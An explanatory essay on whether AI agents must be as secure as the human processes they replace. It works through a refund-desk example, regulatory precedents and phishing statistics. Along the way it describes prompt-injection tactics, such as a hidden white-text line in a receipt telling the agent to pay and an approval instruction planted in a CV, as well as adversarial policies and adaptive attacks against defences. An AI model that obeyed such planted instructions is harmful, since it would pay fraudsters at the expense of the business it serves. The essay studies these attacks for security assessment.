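# Must an AI system be more secure than the process it replaces? The standard and how to make the comparison

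## What does it mean for an AI system to be as secure as the process it replaces?

When an organisation moves a job from people or conventional software to an artificial intelligence (AI) system, it also changes how someone can abuse that job. The parity standard is one proposed test of whether this change is acceptable. It requires the AI system to be at least as hard to attack as the baseline process. The baseline process is the procedure that the AI system replaces, including all the checks, limits and supervisors in that procedure. Security here means resistance to deliberate attack, whether the attacker wants money, private data or a favourable decision.

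### The refund desk

Suppose an online household goods retailer employs 50 clerks to handle refunds. Customers report that a parcel never came or that a lamp arrived broken. A clerk reads the message, checks the photographs and the order record, and pays or refuses the refund. Clerks can approve refunds of up to $100, and larger claims go to a supervisor. The payment software logs every refund, an auditor reads a sample each month, and customers can appeal refusals. The company then gives the clerks' work to an AI agent, which is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) with software tools for looking up orders and issuing payments.

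OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a similar setting, in which a support worker, human or AI, acts for an employer but spends the day reading messages from outsiders, some of whom lie. One customer claims that an earlier refund never went through, and another threatens harm unless they get the money. The employer expects such messages to work occasionally, so it uses fixed software rules to cap what any customer can receive and to flag suspicious emails. OpenAI advises developers to ask what controls a human agent should have in a similar situation and to build those.

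The comparison is therefore between two desks, and comparing only a clerk's judgment with a model's would leave out most of it. Suppose the model accepts twice as many false stories as the average clerk, but the company lowers the limit for unsupervised refunds from $100 to $20. If fraudsters claim the maximum each time and do not file more claims in response, the new desk loses less than half as much to them as the old one did. Conversely, a desk may lose more with a model that resists deception better than any clerk, if the company dismissed the supervisors and stopped the audit when it dismissed the clerks.

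*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) makes the corresponding distinction for AI. It uses "AI model" for the parameters that training produces, and "AI system" for the model plus the surrounding preprocessing software, sensors, logical rules and hardware. The security technologist Bruce Schneier argues in *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (Schneier on Security, 2020) that no pure machine-learning system exists and that most attacks will go through the conventional software. For example, a thief can break into the payment database without having to persuade anyone, whether a clerk or a model handles the payments.

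Part of the baseline process may not appear in any manual. For example, a clerk might mention to a colleague that three complaints have come from the same address this week, and the colleague might remember a fourth. A fair comparison has to count this informal check, even though the company never designed it and may not notice it until it is gone.

### Security, accuracy and safety against accidents

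A refund desk can lose money without an attacker, as when a clerk transposes two digits and pays the wrong customer. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes safety from security by intent. Safety concerns unintended harm, while security concerns harm that an adversary tries to cause. The paper uses the example of a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number that anyone can compute from the message, reveals accidental corruption, but an adversary can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match. Protecting against the adversary requires a message authentication code, which depends on a secret key. Similarly, a check digit at the end of each order number at the refund desk catches a typing slip, but a fraudster who knows the formula can invent order numbers that pass.

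A system can be safe or secure without being both. Lin and colleagues mention a self-driving car that is safe in normal conditions but vulnerable to remote hacking, and a medical system that protects its data well but is unsafe because of its built-in biases.

Accuracy is also distinct from security. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats accuracy as average-case performance and robustness as worst-case performance. It reports that systems optimised for accuracy alone tend to be less robust to attack. An error rate measured on honest customers' claims therefore doesn't show how well the system would withstand a fraudster, who looks for a claim it wrongly approves and then files that claim again.

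The board game Go provides a clear example. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program and far better than any human player. The attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It played Go poorly and lost to human amateurs, but it beat KataGo by luring it into losing a large ring-shaped group of stones. Amateurs who had no hope of beating KataGo in an ordinary game could therefore withstand an attacker that KataGo could not. Human experts then learned the method and used it, without computer help, to beat several superhuman programs.

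KataGo's developer tried to fix the weakness by adding positions from such attacks to the program's training, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new ring attack still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched deeply before each move. These percentages come from a game in which the attacker could practice against a copy of KataGo, so they shouldn't be applied to refunds, but the gap between ordinary skill and resistance to attack does apply there.

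Evidence on language models is similar, though less dramatic. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models, most of them from 2025. The attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker got what they wanted, ranged from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least. Models with higher scores on a hard science test had slightly lower rates, but the correlation was weak (−0.31) and with so few models could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the test, but attackers succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. The pattern was clearer among Claude models, where the more capable ones resisted attacks better. A company choosing an agent for its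 refund desk still could not infer security from a capability score.

### Describing an attack on the desk

Comparing the security of two desks requires a threat model, which states who attacks, what they want, what they can reach, and how much time and money they can spend. In one threat model for the refund desk, the attacker is an outsider with an ordinary customer account who wants refunds on goods that arrived intact, can send messages and photographs, and will spend a weekend and $200. In another, the attacker is an employee who approves false claims for a friend. The desk with the agent might be more secure under one threat model and less secure under the other.

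Published attack success rates also depend on the threat model. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, contestants saw the conversation before writing their attack and knew the exact action they had to trigger. Real attackers seldom know so much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. If someone compared those rates with the share of clerks who fall for a stranger's phone call, the result would reflect differences between the attackers as well as between the AI system and the clerks.

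Attackers usually use social engineering against clerks, which means deceiving or pressuring a person into an action that helps the attacker. NIST's online glossary entry for *social engineering* includes gaining someone's trust to commit fraud. At the refund desk, a caller might pose as a warehouse manager and tell the clerk that a refund is already approved.

The counterpart for a language model is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in what the model reads to make it act for the attacker. The fraudster uploads a delivery receipt with a line in white type on a white background, stating that the claim is approved and that the agent should pay at once. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a language model only predicts the next token, or small piece of text, and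 has no inherent way to separate its owner's instructions from the material it is meant to process. The post gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction to approve the application inside a CV.

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, in which the system's user types the hostile text, from indirect attacks, in which the text comes from an outside resource that the system consults. A refund desk is exposed to both, because a fraudster can write to the agent in the chat window or plant the text on a seller's page that the agent opens to check a price.

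It is less clear how closely prompt injection resembles deceiving a person. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* classes it as social engineering specific to conversational AI. The company's 2026 post prints a hostile email that reads like a routine follow-up from a colleague in human resources and that worked in half of the tests. The email's wording would also suit a human target, but the mechanism David C describes has no close human equivalent, since a clerk who finds an order to pay printed on a customer's receipt can tell that it did not come from the employer.

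An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model makes an error. Here, the fraudster photographs an undamaged vase and changes the pixels slightly, and the model classifies the vase as cracked while a clerk would see no damage. It isn't always clear what counts as an adversarial example. Musser and colleagues point out that people who wear sunglasses also make face recognition harder, and few would call that an attack. A customer who photographs a real scratch in the harshest available light is a borderline case.

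Most of these attacks improve with practice. An adaptive attacker changes method after seeing how the defence responds. If a claim is refused for lack of a receipt, the fraudster includes one next time, and if claims above $100 start going to a supervisor, the fraudster asks for $99. Tests that use a fixed list of known tricks miss this behaviour and can badly overstate security. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports adaptive attacks on 12 published defences for language models. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Tests of the clerks have the same limitation, because turning away last year's scams doesn't show that a desk can stop new ones.

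NIST's *residual risk* entry defines the term as the portion of risk remaining after security measures. At the refund desk, it consists of the false claims under $100 that look right, which the company pays and writes off. Neither desk can eliminate it. David C warns that prompt injection will remain a residual risk that no product can remove, and Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as writing that the problem, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". If attackers will sometimes succeed at both desks, we can't tell whether the agent is as secure as the process it replaces just from the fact that someone has tricked it. The comparison depends on how often attackers succeed, how much money and effort they spend, and how much they take.

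### Equal, better, or good enough

A company can set the requirement in three ways. It can require the agent's desk to be at least as secure as the clerks' desk, which is the parity standard. It can require the agent's desk to be more secure, for example by having half the losses. Or it can set an absolute standard that doesn't depend on how the clerks perform, such as a maximum of 10 successful false claims in every 1,000.

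A system can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose an AI agent handling claims pays 40 of every 1,000 false ones (all figures here are invented). If the clerks it replaced paid 60, the agent meets the parity standard but fails both the standard that requires halving losses and the fixed ceiling of 10. A much better agent that pays 8 in 1,000 stays under the ceiling, but it fails parity at a jeweller's where experienced, suspicious clerks paid only 4. That agent would easily meet parity at the first company, so the result also depends on where the agent is used. A single percentage is a crude measure because it leaves out the size of each loss and the number of attempts the desk attracts.

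*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) describes the same split in critical systems. It says that AI could become more reliable than people and still be orders of magnitude less reliable than the components engineers normally certify for such systems. The passage is about reliability, but the same reasoning applies to failures caused by an attacker. The paper adds that even a vulnerable AI system may improve security where people are the weakest link, which makes sense only under a relative standard.

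Security advice often adopts one form of the standard without naming it. David C writes that where a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model. That test is absolute because it ignores how well people did the job before. OpenAI's question about human controls is relative, but it concerns safeguards, and equal safeguards do not guarantee equal results. An agent with the clerks' $100 limit will lose more than they did if it accepts more false claims. The question is also about the controls a human *should* have, which may be stricter than those the 50 clerks had. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend any level of acceptable risk because, they say, it depends too much on context. Choosing which form should be binding requires considering the costs and who bears them, not just definitions.

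### Replacement, addition and new tasks

Both relative forms need a baseline, and not every use of AI has one. The refund desk as described does, because the agent replaces the clerks, so the company can compare its fraud losses under the agent with the clerks' record. The company should collect that record before the clerks leave, because it can't test them afterward.

In an addition, the clerks stay and the AI system works beside them, perhaps by summarising each claim and suggesting a decision. The right comparison is between the desk with the model and the same desk without it. The model may catch forged receipts that tired clerks overlook, but it also gives the fraudster a new target, since a hidden line in a receipt can distort the summary a busy clerk relies on. Whether the desk remains as secure as before depends on whether clerks still read the claims, which their signatures on refunds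 do not show. Web browsers are another example. People could always browse for themselves, and OpenAI's Atlas browser added an "agent mode" that acts on the user's behalf. According to Fortune, OpenAI acknowledged that this mode "expands the security threat surface".

Other tasks replace no existing process. Suppose the company has its agent read every public complaint about its products and offer refunds to people who never asked for one. No clerk ever did this because it would have cost too much. The only baseline is doing nothing, which pays no false claims, so a literal parity standard would forbid the task unless the agent were impossible to fool. The company can instead use a fixed measure. It can also consider what controls it would have needed for human staff doing the work, but it would then be comparing the agent with a guess.

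Actual deployments mix these cases. After the agent replaces the 50 clerks, each additional claim costs almost nothing to process, so the company opens the desk at night and in ten more languages. The clerks' record provides a comparison for daytime claims in the original language, but there is no earlier process to compare with for night claims or claims in the new languages.

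## Who has set such a standard, and what does it require?

Regulators were comparing new systems with existing ones long before companies used AI agents to handle refunds. Two of the clearest precedents come from French public transport and European elections. The transport rule concerns accidents, while the election rule covered deliberate attacks and was worded similarly to the parity standard.

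### Overall at least as good

French railway engineers use a rule called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good"), which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as comparable systems already in service. French regulations call the rule GAME, with *équivalent* in place of *aussi bon*. According to STRMTG, the French state's technical service for ski lifts and guided transport, a decree of May 2003 introduced the obligation for urban systems, including metros and trams. *Décret n° 2022-664 du 25 avril 2022* (2022) applies the rule to local passenger railway lines.

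The rule now also covers automated road vehicles that carry people or goods on set routes or in set areas. STRMTG's *Principe « GAME »* (2025) explains how an operator can show it complies. The operator chooses a reference system, lists every difference between it and the new one, and shows for each difference that safety has not fallen. "Overall" means that a gain in one part can make up for a weakness in another. For example, if a new shuttle detects cyclists later than the reference shuttle, the operator might justify this by running the new shuttle more slowly.

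This trading has limits. The operator can't count the accidents avoided because passengers take the shuttle instead of driving. By the same reasoning, the household goods retailer couldn't excuse extra fraud at its own refund desk by pointing out that its customers would otherwise shop somewhere less secure.

STRMTG also restricts the choice of reference system. The system must have run for at least two years with a good record. A system with a safety weakness in its record doesn't qualify, because matching an unsafe system would not justify opening a new one. The operator must also account for improvements in engineering practice since the reference system was designed, so the required level can rise over time. The reference must normally be of the same type as the new system, so the baseline is not always the process being replaced. For example, an operator compares an automated shuttle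 with another automated shuttle rather than with a bus driver.

Even then, the operator first follows any applicable regulations or recognised technical standards, and uses comparison only after those. Where no comparable system exists, the operator can carry out a specific safety study instead. On main lines, the French government's *Décret n° 2019-525 du 27 mai 2019* (2019) directs the transport minister to set rules that achieve at least the common European safety targets, which it defines as minimum levels. This standard is absolute, but the decree also lets the national safety authority demand changes to operating rules that fail to maintain the level of safety.

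GAME offers a detailed method of comparison, but it does not cover security. STRMTG's guide excludes vandalism and suspicious packages and leaves attacks on digital systems to a separate cybersecurity analysis, so an operator could complete the GAME demonstration without asking whether someone could hijack the shuttle.

### As secure as voting on paper

The Council of Europe, an intergovernmental organisation separate from the European Union, applied the comparison to security against attackers. In 2003 it set up a group of specialists to write standards for electronic voting. *Towards European standards on e-voting* (2003) gives the group's key assumption that e-voting must be "as secure as traditional ways of casting a vote".

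The Council of Europe's final text, *Legal, operational and technical standards for e-voting* (2004), kept this assumption. It recommended that e-voting "shall be as reliable and secure as" elections and referendums held without electronic means. The principle covered all electoral matters, including any that the detailed standards left out. A recommendation does not bind governments, but according to a drafting record in the Council of Europe's *Key documents*, the group chose "shall" because even a non-binding text must not undermine earlier human rights conventions.

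European election guidance of the time distinguished "secure" from "reliable". The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's constitutional advisers, adopted the *Report on the compatibility of remote voting and electronic voting* in March 2004. The report calls a voting system secure if it can withstand deliberate attack, and reliable if it works despite shortcomings in its hardware or software. Under those definitions, the 2004 recommendation set a parity standard for security, though for conventional software and not for AI.

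The standard would have been hard to apply because the recommendation referred only to elections without electronic means and did not specify which kind. If a country wants to introduce internet voting from home, the baseline is much stricter about coercion if everyone already votes in a booth than if most people vote by post, because a relative can watch someone fill in a postal ballot at home. The detailed security standards did not compare anything with paper. They required teams of at least two people for critical technical work, encryption for votes that leave controlled premises, and resistance to attacks that try to take the service offline.

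In 2006 two computer scientists, McGaley and Gibson, argued in *A Critical Analysis of the Council of Europe Recommendations on e-voting* that the standards lacked ambition and did not set particularly challenging quality criteria. They warned that if a standard is too abstract, no one can decide whether a system meets it. They also knew of no European country that had yet developed the certification process the standards called for. In *Report on the possible update of the Council of Europe Recommendation Rec(2004)11*, Driza Maurer (2013) added that certifiers need a complete list of requirements to check a system against, which the recommendation did not supply. She reported that governments' representatives wanted a clearer distinction between voting machines in polling stations and voting over the internet. These objections concern the whole recommendation, but they apply especially to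 the sentence that requires equal security without giving a way to measure it.

The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2017)5* (2017) repealed the 2004 text and dropped the comparison. Under it, governments should respect the principles of democratic elections and counter risks, especially those specific to e-voting. The new standards also require more evidence. Voters must be able to check that the system recorded their intention accurately, and there must be sound evidence that the result includes every authentic vote. People should be able to verify that evidence by means independent of the voting system. This may be more than paper voting offers, since a voter who drops a ballot into a box usually can't follow it through the count.

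The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Memorandum to Recommendation CM/Rec(2017)5* (2017) keeps a small part of the older idea by saying that introducing electronic methods must not undermine the principles. But the standard is now those principles rather than the previous way of voting. The memorandum also says that e-voting may need to apply one principle more strictly and another less strictly. It says the repeal was meant to avoid confusion over which texts apply. A further reason may be that paper is a poor guide to some electronic risks. For example, an attacker who alters one piece of software might change votes in every district at once, and paper voting has no close equivalent.

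### The careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also uses people as the benchmark. It requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

This is stricter than comparing the vehicles with the drivers they replace, some of whom are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. At the refund desk, it would mean comparing the AI agent with a clerk who checks every photograph and follows every rule, even if few of the 50 clerks ever did. An idealised baseline has the advantage that past poor performance doesn't lower the requirement. But someone has to decide what the ideal clerk would have noticed, and that can't be worked out from the company's fraud records.

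The benchmark also covers safety but not sabotage. Comiter's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a paper for Harvard's Belfer Center, describes how a few pieces of tape on a stop sign could make a self-driving car's software misread it. A human driver would still recognise the sign under dirt or graffiti.

### Comiter's suitability test

Marcus Comiter, then a doctoral student in computer science at Harvard, did not propose that AI systems be as secure as what they replace. He proposed that organisations carry out an "AI suitability test" before building a system, and that they also apply it to systems already in use. The test has five questions:

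- **Value:** What economic and social benefit does the AI system add? Comiter accepts that the answer will be subjective, but the organisation should be able to defend it to an auditor.
- **Ease of attack:** How easily could an adversary attack the system? Public training data makes an attack easier, as does data that an outsider could collect independently.
- **Damage:** How likely is an attack, and what would it cause? The organisation might hire people to attack the system as a trial, or consult the police and academics.
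- **Opportunity cost:** What does society or the organisation lose by not using the system?
- **Alternatives:** Can something other than AI do the job?

The organisation weighs the answers and decides whether to use AI fully, to a limited extent under human oversight, or not at all. In many cases Comiter favours limited use, with AI assisting people without fully replacing them, to limit the effect of a successful attack. He gives no formula for weighing the answers, but suggests looking at the cost analysis that the US road safety regulator uses. He also proposes that regulators treat an organisation more leniently after an attack if it carried out the test in good faith.

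His example of a system that might fail is military software that classifies an adversary's aircraft from their radar signatures. Suppose the military collects its own training data, encrypts it and detects every intruder, so the adversary never sees the data. Secrecy is often an important defence, but it helps much less here because the adversary owns the aircraft. It can fly them past its own radar, build a similar dataset and train a substitute model. It can then look for changes to an aircraft's signature that fool the substitute, and try them against the real system. The Belfer Center paper adds that the adversary could corrupt the training data by altering its aircraft while the military is still collecting that data.

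Comiter concludes that AI may not suit this job if the organisation judges it easy to attack. The example shows a real weakness, but not whether AI would be less secure than the process it would replace. Radar operators also rely on signatures, and an adversary that controls its own aircraft can try to deceive them. A parity standard would require the military to test both the AI system and the operators, whereas Comiter's question is only how easy the AI system is to attack.

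The example that passes is a social network's filter for extremist content. Comiter considers the filter valuable but vulnerable. In his view, a successful attack would at worst make it ineffective, leaving the network no worse off than without a filter. The alternatives are weak because perhaps only AI can check the volume of material that users post each day. AI therefore suits the task, but the network should still have people audit samples of posts and increase human review if the audits suggest that someone has beaten the filter.

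This argument assumes that nothing filtered posts before the software was installed. If the network had dismissed 2,000 human moderators when it installed the software, an attack that disabled the filter would leave users worse off than before. The argument also assumes that attackers only want to get their own posts through. Elsewhere in the paper, Comiter describes attacks that set off so many false alarms that the operator loses faith in a system and switches it off. An attacker could use that method against a content filter to get a rival's lawful posts removed, a problem that a network without a filter doesn't have.

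Comiter's test and the parity standard can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose the retailer's AI agent saves $2 million a year in wages but loses $200,000 more to fraud than the clerks did (both figures are invented). The agent fails the parity standard but could pass Comiter's test, because its value outweighs the damage. An agent that loses slightly less to fraud than the clerks but saves nothing else meets the parity standard, though Comiter would see little reason to adopt it. His test makes the trade-off explicit, which is useful to a company that bears its own losses but less reassuring when the organisation gets the savings and its customers suffer the fraud.

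### What AI rules ask for

Official rules on AI tend to follow either Comiter's approach of weighing costs and benefits or an absolute standard.

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, took the first approach. Its March 2024 memorandum M-24-10 covered AI that affects people's safety or rights. If an agency couldn't quantify the benefits, OMB asked it to show that AI suited the task better than alternative strategies. An agency could show this general suitability without testing how easily someone could deceive its existing staff. In April 2025, OMB replaced the memorandum with M-25-21, which requires an impact assessment before an agency deploys "high-impact" AI.

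In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), cyber agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries also advise operators to weigh the business case for AI before they adopt it. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and power stations. The agencies also advise operators to keep human oversight and make sure the equipment can fail safely.

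Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is closer to an absolute standard. It will require high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. The article names several kinds of attack, including corrupted training data and inputs designed to cause errors. Security measures must suit the circumstances and the risks, but the article doesn't give a number or define "appropriate" by comparison with the people or software that did the job before.

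| Text | What it measures the new system against | Security or safety? | Kind of standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| French GAME rule | A proven, comparable system | Safety | Parity |
| Council of Europe, 2004 | Voting without electronic means | Security and reliability | Parity |
| Council of Europe, 2017 | Principles of democratic elections | Both | Absolute |
| Automated Vehicles Act | Careful and competent drivers | Safety | Parity with an idealised baseline |
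| Comiter | Value, damage and alternatives | Security | Weighing |
| OMB, 2024 | Alternative strategies | General suitability | Weighing |
| Guidance on operational technology | The business case for AI | Both | Weighing |
| AI Act, Article 15 | An "appropriate" level | Security | Absolute, without a number |

None of the AI texts in the table requires an AI system to be as secure as the process it replaces. European identity-proofing law comes closer, because it has compared remote checks with in-person ones. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's advice on language models sets an absolute test. A retailer that adopted the parity standard for its refund desk would therefore be setting its own rule. It would also have to make the choices that STRMTG makes for shuttle operators, including how long a record to use and whether the clerks' desk was secure enough to serve as a reference.

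## How secure are the people and procedures being replaced?

A retailer that wants to use its clerks as the baseline for an AI system's security needs to know how often people in such jobs give attackers what they want. Most measurements concern phishing, in which an attacker sends a message that seems to come from a trusted source to get the recipient to click a harmful link or enter a password. Many organisations send their own staff harmless imitations of these messages and count the clicks. There is less evidence on refund fraud and bribery, and it consists mostly of individual cases and totals of reported losses.

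### How often staff click

The most detailed measurements come from UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system in California. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight months of tests on 19,789 employees there. Each employee received about one imitation phishing email a month, drawn from a set of ten. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked the link in an email about their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked the link in one about the vacation policy.

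In the first month 9.7% of employees clicked, and by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once. An attacker also rarely needs a particular employee to click. If each recipient has an independent 10% chance of clicking, an email to 20 people has an 88% chance of getting at least one click. Similarly, a fraudster refused by one refund clerk can try again and hope to get a different one.

The hospital also tested whether training helps by randomly assigning employees to five groups. In one group, people who clicked saw only an error page. In the other four, they saw training material, as a page to read or interactive questions. The trained groups' click rate averaged 1.7 percentage points lower. Employees who had just taken the compulsory annual security course clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year earlier. People who finished the interactive training were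 19% less likely to click later, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

Two other large studies had similar results. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain et al., 2021) found that voluntary training after a click did not help a company's employees and may have made them more susceptible to phishing. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) also found training ineffective. A training certificate is therefore not good evidence that a clerk will resist fraud.

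### Reported breaches and losses

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches. It finds a "human element" in 62% of them, a category that includes mistakes as well as deception. Attackers first got in through software flaws in 31% of breaches, phishing in 16%, and pretexting (inventing a story to win someone's trust) in 6%.

These percentages are shares of successful attacks, so they don't show how many attempts staff stopped. If a company fixed all its software flaws, the human share of its breaches would rise even though its staff were no easier to fool.

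Loss figures have a similar gap. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts $20.9 billion in reported losses to internet crime in 2025, 26% more than the year before. The category closest to office work is business email compromise, in which the attacker typically poses as a supplier, lawyer or manager and gets someone to send a payment to the wrong account. The FBI received 24,768 such complaints, with losses totaling $3.05 billion, an average of about $123,000. A clerk with a $100 refund limit can't lose that much on one claim, so these losses depend on how much money people are allowed to send as well as how easily they are deceived.

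### When the attacker uses AI

The hospital sent the same few messages to thousands of people. An attacker can also research each target and write to them individually, which used to take a lot of time. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, measured what happens when AI does this work. They recruited 101 people through university flyers and mailing lists and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. Each person then received one of four kinds of email:

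- Adapted spam got clicks from 12% of recipients.
- Emails by human experts, aimed at university researchers in general, got 54%.
- Emails that an AI system wrote after researching the recipient online also got 54%.
- AI emails that people checked and sometimes edited got 56%.

The experiment shows that tailored emails work much better than generic ones, but it is weaker evidence that AI matches human experts. With about 25 people in each group, the true click rate for the fully automated emails could plausibly be between 35% and 71%. A formatting error also changed how the link appeared in 11 of the 24 expert emails. Of those 11 recipients, 8 clicked, compared with 5 of the other 13 (38%).

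The difference in cost is clearer. Researching and writing an email by hand took about 34 minutes per target, while the automated system cost about four cents per email. The lower cost matters even if AI never writes a more persuasive email than an expert. Suppose criminals could tailor only 5% of their emails by hand and sent generic spam to everyone else. At the rates in this experiment, about 14% of recipients would click. If AI let them tailor every email, 54% would.

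A second experiment tested longer deceptions. In a romance-baiting scam, the criminal builds an emotional relationship by text over weeks and then steers the victim into a fake investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), 22 volunteers chatted on WhatsApp for a week with two partners. The volunteers believed both were human, but one was an AI agent that added typing errors and delays to its messages. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI agent persuaded 46% of the volunteers, and the human partner persuaded 18%.

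With 22 volunteers, those percentages represent 10 and 4 people. The two partners also recommended different apps, a productivity tool and a puzzle game, which may explain part of the gap. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, so professional scammers might have done better. The volunteers had agreed to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas a real target can stop replying. Even so, the volunteers reported more trust in the AI agent and sent it most of their messages.

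Criminals already use these tools, though mostly to help human scammers. Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders from scam operations about AI, and all of them said they used ChatGPT daily, for example to translate messages or draft replies. None described an operation that had automated the whole scam, and insiders said trafficked workers were still cheaper.

The effect is harder to see in national figures. The FBI counted AI-related complaints for the first time in 2025 and recorded $893 million in losses, about 4% of all recorded losses. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, the bureau said this may be an undercount, and victims often can't tell how a scammer wrote a message. Losses to business email compromise have changed little, at $2.95 billion in 2023, $2.77 billion in 2024 and $3.05 billion in 2025.

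For a refund desk, forged documents may matter more than emails. A November 2025 post on Schneier on Security quotes a Financial Times report on AI-generated expense receipts with creased paper, signatures and items that match real menus. Most were too convincing for human reviewers to catch, so companies were turning to detection software.

Comparing an AI agent with an old record of the clerks' performance can therefore be misleading. Suppose that in 2020, when most forged receipts were clumsy, the clerks paid 30 of every 1,000 false claims, and that they would pay 60 of every 1,000 now (these figures are invented). An agent that pays 40 of every 1,000 false claims today looks worse than the clerks' old record but is better than the clerks would be now. The opposite mistake is to test the agent on false claims from 2020 and compare it with the clerks' current losses, which would make the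 agent look better than it is. The company needs to test both in the same period and against the same kinds of attacker. To keep the comparison current after most of the clerks leave, it could have a few of them continue to process a random sample of claims.

### Bribery, pressure and answering strangers

Click rates also don't measure attacks that employees knowingly help with. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had paid support staff outside the United States to copy customer data that the staff needed for their work. The criminals obtained names, addresses, images of identity documents and partial bank details for about 69,000 customers, and planned to use the data to pose as Coinbase and trick customers into handing over their cryptocurrency. They also demanded $20 million from Coinbase to keep the theft quiet. Coinbase refused, and estimated that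 the incident would cost it between $180 million and $400 million.

The support staff could see customer records, but they could not see passwords or move customers' money, which reduced the damage. A full comparison with an AI system would also need the share of bribe offers that staff accept. Nobody knows that figure, because staff who refuse a bribe may never report the offer.

Some insiders are attackers from the start. The FBI identified dozens of companies hit by a scheme in which North Korean computer workers got remote jobs under false pretences. Some of the workers then used their access to steal data.

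Attackers can also pressure people into complying. An essay on Schneier on Security describes a caller in the 1990s and 2000s who posed as a police officer and, over long phone calls, convinced managers of fast-food restaurants to strip-search their employees. According to the essay, most people can spot most scams, but this caller succeeded by claiming an authority the managers were used to obeying.

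The closest real case to the refund desk comes from luxury hotels. According to a November 2026 post on the same site, attackers used a fake booking request to get into a reservations inbox, copied genuine refund requests and got fraudulent ones approved. The usual advice not to click on links does little to help reservations staff, whose job is to answer strangers' emails. The post adds that the hotels' guest-first culture punishes staff who hesitate, and that splitting security between a hotel's owner, operator and brand leaves nobody accountable.

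This case suggests that testing individual employees can miss the main weakness. More suspicious staff might have caught the fake booking, but a rule that refunds go only to the card used for payment might have stopped the fraud even after the attackers got in.

### Why the figures are hard to use

The published rates range from below 2% to above 50%. Some of the low rates come from companies' own tests. Ucar's *2026 Verizon DBIR* gives Verizon's median click rates as 1.4% for simulated phishing by email and 2% for calls and text messages. Ucar runs Keepnet, which supplied data to Verizon and sells products for managing human risk.

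| Source | People tested | What counts as success for the attacker | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ucar, citing Verizon | Staff at many companies | Click, by email | 1.4% (median) |
| Ho and colleagues | Hospital staff | Click, by email | 1.8% to 30.8% |
| Heiding and colleagues | University recruits | Click, generic email | 12% |
| Heiding and colleagues | University recruits | Click, tailored AI email | 54% |
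| Gressel and colleagues | Volunteers, after a week of chat | Installing an app, human partner | 18% |
| Gressel and colleagues | Volunteers, after a week of chat | Installing an app, AI partner | 46% |

These differences don't show that hospital staff are more careful than university recruits. Within the hospital, the choice of email changed the click rate by 29 percentage points, far more than training did. A company could make its clerks look secure by sending them the password email, or justify replacing them by sending the one about vacations. Rozema and Davis used the NIST Phish Scale, which rates how hard an email is for people to recognise as phishing. Two tests are easier to compare if both report such a rating.

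The tests also remove some of the protection staff normally have. The hospital set its email filters to let the imitation messages through, because the filters would otherwise have blocked some of them. This was reasonable for a study of training, but the results leave out the filtering that is part of the baseline process.

A click also doesn't always lead to a loss. The employee may not enter a password, a second login step may stop the attacker, or a bank may hold the payment. Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of how often a click leads to a payoff for the attacker, so they used rates from online marketing, which ranged from 0.6% to 7.9%. If 54% of people click, those rates imply that the attacker profits from between 3 and 43 of every 1,000 emails. That range is too wide to show whether an AI system that loses money on 20 of every 1,000 attempts is better or worse than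 the staff.

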